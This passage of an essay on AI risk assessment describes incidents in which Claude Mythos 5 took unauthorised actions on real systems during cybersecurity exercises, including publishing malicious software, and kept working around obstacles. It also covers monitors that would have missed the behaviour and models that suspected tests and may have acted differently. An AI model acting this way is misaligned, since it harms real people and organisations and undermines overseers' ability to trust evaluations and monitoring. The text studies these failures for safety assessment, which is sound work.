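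Limited capability can also make other weaknesses tolerable for a time. In a 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks with a model at that level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Once developers can no longer rely on limited capability, they may immediately need better monitoring and security, which take time to put in place.

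The public may also learn the results of an assessment late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI could speed up AI research too much for people to manage the risks. With extensive access to non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date the assessment covered.

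An expiry condition based on a test score works only if the test can still measure the ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If a test is too easy to distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one, the score may not change even when a model has passed the limit on its ability. It would be safer to also set a date after which the evidence expires, whatever the score.

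METR argued in June 2026 that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than a single check when it releases a model. A release check would miss a model that is kept internal, such as Anthropic's, even though the company's staff may use it for work where sabotage or a serious error would do great harm.

### Actions on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

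Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. None was a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and offered no permitted way to succeed. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, three runs of the exercise before release would have had a 99 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Thousands more of the old tests would probably have missed it, because they did not include the situation in which it was common. Similarly, Ariane 5's guidance unit was certain to fail on a trajectory that nobody had simulated.

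All four incidents involved exercises from one outside supplier, but the same behaviour occurred elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

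Anthropic considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything and the released models have extra safeguards. That argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, but less reassuring about the wider tendency to keep trying to complete a task after being blocked. In its earlier risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model, like Claude Opus 4.6 before it, could sometimes take concerning actions to work around obstacles to a task. The tendency therefore isn't unique to Mythos 5, but these observations don't show how often customers would encounter it, because their tasks and safeguards are different.

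The incidents are also evidence of how well Anthropic would notice a failure. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set containing a January incident, which Anthropic found in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity, which is good evidence that such incidents were rare in that collection. But even if the four were a random sample, finding all of them supports only the claim that the search misses fewer than 53 per cent of such incidents.

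Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Its new offline monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier model checks another, and warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. People don't fully understand the monitoring model either, so it is not the simple guard that Bloomfield and Rushby had in mind.

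Cutting the internet connection is much closer to such a guard. An engineer can check that the connection is cut without understanding the model, and Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. But a customer who wants an agent to book flights or manage a website can't cut the connection.

### Models that suspect a test

Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value, and it later wrote that it should not have. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the AISI incident by recreating it in simulation. The researchers found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results,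 though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated.

Good behaviour in a test can have more than one explanation. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Training may explain the improvement, because Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, one of the faults behind the incidents, on a test kept separate from the training. But the newer models may instead have been better at recognising a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

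The question became more pressing in December, when AISI reported that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without changing its behaviour, and its test results would then still be useful, but testers need some evidence that its behaviour stays the same.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the blogger cheema (2026), examined what Anthropic had published about the same model. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The 43 per cent can't be compared directly with AISI's 96 per cent, because the tests were different and AISI measured whether the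 model considered the possibility of a test, not whether this influenced a choice. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Awareness of a test might make a model more careful, or more reckless if nobody real seems to be at risk.

The value of a clean test result depends on how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Suppose that a model completes 1,000 independent test runs without a harmful action, and that it suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, all 1,000 runs count, and the 3/*n* bound puts its rate of harmful action at no more than about 0.3 per cent in situations like those in the test. If suspicion might have prevented harmful actions, only the other 40 runs are evidence of how the model behaves when it believes its work is real,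 and the bound is about 7 per cent.
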